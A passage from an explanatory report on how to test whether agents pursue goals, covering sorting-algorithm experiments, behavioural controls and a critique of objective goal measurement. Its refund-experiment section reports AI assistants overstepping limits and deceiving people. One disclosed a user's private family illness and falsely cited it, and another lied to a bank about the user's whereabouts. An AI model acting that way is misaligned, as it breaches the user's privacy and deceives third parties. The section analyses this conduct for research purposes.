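A falling success rate doesn't refute the first premise, since longer detours also demand more ability. Where the failed runs ended is more informative. In the invented data, 12 of the 73 failures at d = 16 ended in the room next to A, which suggests that the agent was still heading for A in those runs. If most of the 73 parcels had ended back at the start, the agent might have given up delivery for some other outcome.

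A steady outcome is weak evidence of a goal by itself, and so is a smooth dose-response curve. If someone shakes a slightly tilted tray of marbles with a ridge across the middle, the marbles gradually jump the ridge and collect at the lower end. Fewer of them cross a higher ridge in a minute, so one could plot the fraction that cross against the ridge's height and find a half-success dose, the height that half of them cross. But the marbles only bounce against the ridge until a shake happens to throw them over.

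The second premise excludes the marbles because they never change their means. To test it, the experimenter has to compare the agent's route with the obstacle. For example, the parcel wall could be open on the left in half of the runs and on the right in the rest. An agent that sees the opening should turn towards it in both cases, while one that always turns left at a wall will go the wrong way in half of the runs.

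Some habits produce more varied behavior. A robot that keeps its left side against any wall it meets will take a different path around each one without changing its rule. Whether it has changed its means depends on whether we describe the path or the rule. The same problem is clearer in a system whose rules anyone can read.

### An array of numbers that sorts itself

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) looked for rerouting in sorting algorithms, short programs that put a list of numbers in order. They used sorting as a simple model of how a growing body arranges its organs along one axis.

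Normally one controller reads the whole array and moves the numbers. Zhang and colleagues also built "cell-view" versions, in which each number is a cell that runs its own copy of a rule, in parallel with all the others:

- In **bubble sort**, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is larger.
- In **insertion sort**, a cell swaps with a larger left neighbour, but only once the cells to its left are in order.
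- In **selection sort**, a cell aims first for the leftmost position. If it is smaller than the cell there, the two swap. Otherwise its target moves one place to the right.

The obstacles were frozen cells, and the dose was their number, from 0 to 3. A movable frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can swap with it, while an immovable one takes part in no swaps. At the end of each run, the researchers counted errors, meaning cells smaller than the cell on their left. The table gives averages over 100 runs of the cell-view versions, plus one row of calculated values.

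| Rule and type of frozen cell | 1 frozen | 2 frozen | 3 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, movable | 0 | 0.80 | 2.64 |
| Selection sort, movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Bubble sort, immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Bubble sort, immovable (calculated) | 1.90 | 3.67 | 5.35 |
| Selection sort, immovable | 1.00 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

The cell-view versions made fewer errors than the traditional ones. Among the cell-view versions, bubble sort made the fewest errors with movable frozen cells and the most with immovable ones, and selection sort did the reverse.

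The outcome also changed as the dose rose, because the arrays were no longer fully sorted. Some of the errors were unavoidable, since no method can sort the whole array unless an immovable cell happens to start in its right place. With one such cell, the minimum is almost exactly one error, which selection sort achieved.

Bubble sort left nearly twice as many errors because its cells can swap only with their neighbours, so none can get past an immovable frozen cell. The cells on each side sort themselves separately, which usually leaves one error on either side of the frozen cell. The calculated row shows how many errors this would produce in a randomly ordered array of 100 different numbers. The calculation uses only the local rule and closely matches the measured averages.

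Bubble sort's zero has a similar explanation. With one movable frozen cell, any two neighbours in the wrong order include at least one working cell, which makes the swap. With two or three, both cells in a pair that is in the wrong order may be frozen, and neither will start the swap.

### Measuring steps backwards

Zhang and colleagues also measured delayed gratification, a temporary move away from a goal that allows a later gain. It is what Levin's dog needs to get round the fence. They tracked sortedness, the percentage of cells in the right order relative to the cell before them. When sortedness fell and then rose again, they calculated

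delayed gratification = (rise − fall) / fall

If sortedness falls by 4 points and then rises by 5, the score is the net gain of 1 point divided by the fall of 4, or 0.25. One figure's caption describes the score as the rise divided by the fall, which would make every score higher by 1. The first formula fits the published values better, since a rise-to-fall ratio of 0.24 would mean that the array regained only about a quarter of what it lost.

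| Cell-view rule | 0 frozen | 1 frozen | 2 frozen | 3 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Insertion sort | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.19 |

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of frozen cells because something moving at random also goes backwards at times. They concluded from the rising scores of bubble and insertion sort that these algorithms backtrack "in a context-sensitive manner" and not at random. Selection sort showed no clear trend.

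But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more backtracking. A fall of 8 points followed by a rise of 8 scores 0, while a fall of 1 followed by a rise of 2 scores 1. The formula measures how far a rise exceeds the fall before it, not how deep or frequent the falls are. Their observation that arrays with more frozen cells had several separate dips in sortedness is better evidence of more backtracking.

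Aimless movement can also score above zero, depending on how the score is calculated. Suppose a quantity goes up or down by one point on each toss of a fair coin. Adding up all the rises and all the falls before applying the formula gives a score of 0 in the long run. Applying the formula to each dip and then averaging gives about 0.39, because a short fall before a long rise produces a very large value. That is higher than any of the bubble sort scores, and it isn't clear from the formula which calculation produced them. Sortedness doesn't behave exactly like a coin toss, so 0.39 isn't the right baseline for it. Cells that swap at random, with the same frozen cells among them, would provide a better one. Obstacles restrict random movement too, so its score might also change with the dose.

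The traditional versions of bubble and insertion sort showed the same rising trend. In those versions a single controller works through a fixed series of comparisons, so the rise doesn't depend on cells acting separately.

### Problem-solving or a by-product

Zhang and colleagues interpret the results as a simple form of problem-solving that nobody wrote into the program. No cell has an instruction for dealing with a frozen neighbour, and no cell monitors the order of the whole array. They suggest that this lack of monitoring may even help, because a program that checked its overall progress might not make moves that set it back. They use a deliberately minimal definition of a goal as any end state that a system can reach, at least some of the time, despite obstacles. They also write that "there is no magic here" and that everything the arrays do follows from the rules.

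The backtracking can be read as just a by-product of those rules. Zhang and colleagues illustrate going round a frozen cell with an example in which a cell with the value 3 can't enter the third position, so it swaps into the fourth. Sortedness falls, then rises when the cells with the values 5 and 6 swap. This looks like ordinary selection sort, in which a cell that can't enter its target position tries the next one to the right. Selection sort is also the only rule whose backtracking showed no clear relation to the number of frozen cells.

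In the forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, the pseudonymous user vladiim makes a similar argument about another result from the same experiment. In arrays that mixed two rules, cells with the same rule tended to gather during sorting, although no cell could detect another's rule. Drawing on criticism by the podcaster Brett Hall, vladiim replies that giving each number its own local rule turns sorting into an agent-based simulation, and that simple local rules have been known to produce complex patterns since the Game of Life in 1970. A forum post carries little authority, but Zhang and colleagues' own follow-up experiment supports this argument, suggesting that the clusters form because selection sort is faster, so its cells reach their places first.

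When repeated numbers allowed the clusters to survive to the end, the final share of neighbours with the same rule was 0.65 or 0.70, depending on the mixture. Zhang and colleagues describe this as evidence that the clustering can "aim for a specific parameter value". To support that claim, they would need to break up the clusters during a run and see whether they formed again. Another of their experiments shows that a stable final value isn't enough. When bubble sort cells sorted downwards and selection sort cells sorted upwards in one array, the array settled at a sortedness of 42.5%, which neither rule is designed to produce.

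The deflationary account of the arrays can't really be wrong, because the rules are known. It's more useful to ask whether describing an array as having a goal helps to predict what it will do. If the goal is a sorted array, the array should get as close to sorted as the obstacle allows. With one frozen cell, that prediction is right for bubble sort with a movable cell (0 errors when 0 is possible) and for selection sort with an immovable one (1.0 when about 1 is possible). It's wrong in the other two cases, where bubble sort with an immovable cell leaves 1.91 errors instead of 1 and selection sort with a movable one leaves 2.24 instead of 0. We need the local rules to know in advance when the prediction will fail.

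So the goal is a useful summary of what an undamaged array does, but it poorly predicts what a damaged one will do. For a large language model, however, nobody has a short list of rules to use instead, so a prediction based on its apparent goal may be the best one available.

### Controls for chance and habit

A random walker with the same start, walls and step limit shows how often the parcel would reach room A by chance. In the other controls, the experimenter changes either the obstacle or the outcome. The table lists the predictions of three explanations of the parcel agent's behaviour.

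| Change | Pursuing delivery | Following a habit | Moving at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wall appears away from the route | Carries on as usual | May turn because there is a wall | No change |
| Room A moves, and the agent learns where | Heads for the new place | Heads for the old place | Favours neither place |
| Room A closes, and the agent learns this | Stops or reports it | Walks the old route | No change |
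| The recipient no longer needs the parcel | Stops looking for a way round | Keeps going round the wall | No change |

The off-route wall tests whether the agent responds to being blocked or to walls in general. The equivalent control in the sorting array would be to place the smallest number at the far left, where no other cell needs to pass it, and freeze it. If obstruction caused the increase in backtracking scores, they should stay the same under this control. But both interpretations of the experiment predict this result, so the control can't distinguish between them.

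In the controls that move or close the room, the agent has to learn about the change. Otherwise an agent that wants to deliver the parcel will walk to the old place, just as an agent acting from habit would. The experimenter also needs the direct test of ability described earlier, because an agent may know where the new room is and still be unable to find a route there.

Behaviour after the room closes is hard to interpret without the ordinary runs for comparison. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. No path is better than any other, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one searching for cheese. Telling them apart requires checking whether the mouse behaves differently when there is cheese to find.

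The last control in the table is a form of outcome devaluation, which psychologists use to distinguish actions aimed at a result from habits. In a 1981 study by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and were given another kind without pressing. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the lever food and others ill after they ate the other food. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had come to dislike the lever food pressed it less.

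The lever delivered no food in that final test, so the rats couldn't learn during it that pressing now led to unpleasant food. They had to combine what they already knew about the lever with the food's new value. A rat pressing purely from habit would have pressed as often as before.

After step 4, the experimenter could send the parcel agent a message saying that the recipient has already received a replacement. A control group would get a message of the same length about somebody else's parcel. Neither message should tell the agent to stop, since stopping would then show only that it follows instructions. If the agent pursues delivery for the recipient's sake, it should try less hard to get round the wall in the first group than in the control group. The agents that drifted from their goals by copying their own earlier behaviour might well do badly on this test.

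An agent that keeps going may be acting from habit, or it may be taking its instruction literally, with the goal of putting the parcel in room A whether or not anyone needs it. Moving the room as well would help to separate these explanations, because an agent acting from habit would keep to its old route instead of going to the room's new location.

Experimenters can't run a devaluation test on the sorting arrays, because nothing in an array could respond to information that a sorted order was no longer worth having. Reversing every cell's comparison partway through would presumably make the array start sorting downwards, but this would replace the rules themselves, whereas the rats and the parcel agent only receive information.

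### Six assistants and a refund they couldn't get

Persistence can also come from how an experimenter sets up the task. In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), Matilda Glynn-Henley asked six AI assistants to recover £350 for a cancelled train from London to Glasgow. The user had missed the 28-day deadline for claims by a week. The assistants could read the live web, but the experiment intercepted everything they sent, and a language model wrote the replies from railway companies, banks and officials.

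None of the six assistants got the refund. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of the local member of parliament. Opus 5.5 sent eight messages in 12 simulated weeks. GPT-6 Astra asked the rail regulator about the law and wrote to free university legal clinics. All six asked the user's bank to reverse the payment.

The assistants certainly varied their methods, sometimes in ways the user might have objected to. Fable 5.1 found a private email about the user's mother's illness, told five organisations about the illness and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. When the bank asked for identity checks, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed first that the user was abroad and later that she was somewhere remote without a phone signal.

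The user's instruction demanded persistence, so the behavior of these systems, and of Grok in particular, doesn't by itself show that they were determined to get the money. The instruction included "Try everything possible to get it done, I don’t care what it takes" and told the assistant to look for other ways if anything required her help. She was then unavailable, so no assistant could ask her whether to stop.

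The software also led to further attempts. It woke an idle assistant whenever new mail arrived and at 9:00 and 17:00 every day, for up to 168 scheduled check-ins over twelve weeks. A run ended only with a refund or when it reached a limit on time, tokens, generation or spending, so an assistant couldn't end it by deciding that the claim was hopeless. *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the system automatically prompted the assistants to continue after they finished a stretch of work. It adds that the simulated recipients' quick replies may have increased the number of messages.

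The check-ins don't fully explain how many messages Grok sent. Opus 5.5 had the same schedule and wrote very little, and 30 check-ins in 15 days would account for Grok's total only if it sent about six messages each time. The difference between the models may be real, but each one ran only once. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* makes the same point and adds that Gemini recognised that it was being evaluated after an error in a web form, which may have affected its later behaviour.

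The runs also differed in length. Grok's run ended with no refund and more than nine weeks left, so it must have reached one of the other limits. Grok sent 23 times as many messages as Opus 5.5 in total, but about 130 times as many per week.

A count of messages is a poor measure of goal persistence because it combines retrying the same route with trying a new one. Muse Spark 1.3 was the only assistant to send emails in all twelve weeks, but according to iXBT, 54 of its 69 messages went to the bank. Much of the bank's correspondence with the six assistants concerned identity checks that none of them could complete. Counting the different routes an assistant tried would better show whether it changed its means.

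The experiment had no baseline runs in which the claim was made in time, and it did not vary the strength of the perturbation. It also offered no way to obtain the refund, and a test of persistence needs at least one route that can succeed. A follow-up could leave one difficult route open and vary the number of check-ins. If the rate of messages rose in proportion to the check-ins, much of the persistence would come from the software. Another group of assistants could receive an email showing that the train company had already paid. An assistant that kept writing to the bank after reading the email would be hard to describe as pursuing a refund for the user.

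### Whether goals can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard think that no set of controls can make goal-directedness an objective property. They start from a 2024 definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is trying to bring that outcome about. A mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese therefore scores higher than one that wanders at random.

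They accept that better mathematics could fix some odd cases, such as the maze with no cheese, and that Everitt and colleagues' correction for ability might help with others. The deeper problem is deciding which goal to test. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want the cheese now or be content to eat it later. We can always add another condition to the goal's description, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit both versions equally well.

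Another difficulty is that the usual models assume that only one agent makes decisions. If two mice smell the same cheese, each may change direction because of what the other does, and each may need to guess what the other expects. The calculations quickly become unmanageable. The refund experiment was partly like this, since each message could draw a reply and each reply reactivated the assistant. It's hard to say how much of the resulting exchange came from the assistant alone.

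Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem either, because different internal arrangements can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a reason to doubt that goals can be read from weights, but it has less bearing on the probes described earlier in this report, which read a model's activity while it was working on a task.

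Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well a model of an agent fits it, and that several models may fit equally well. They recommend observing agents in realistic simulations, where researchers can vary the constraints and study features such as persistence without first defining a goal.

The argument is right that the observer chooses the outcome, and the parcel agent's half-success dose changes with that choice. But once the experimenter has stated an outcome rule, the result no longer depends on the observer. Anyone who repeats the invented experiment with the room A rule should find about 60 deliveries in 100 with an 8-step detour. If they find 20, the original claim was wrong, regardless of how we define a goal.

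Stating the rule also lets researchers test one description of a goal against another. "The parcel is in room A" and "the recipient has the parcel" predict the same behaviour until the recipient moves to another room. If the agent follows the recipient, the second description is better. This kind of test is compatible with Rajcic and Søgaard's position, since they don't reject measures of goal-directedness as practical tools. They ask researchers to be open about the assumptions and to use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable.

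However, the experimenter can test only a finite list of descriptions of the agent's goal, and the results can't distinguish between descriptions that predict the same behavior in every condition tried so far. For example, if the recipient has been in room A during every run, even a perfect dose-response curve can't show whether the agent would go to the recipient or to room A if the recipient were elsewhere.
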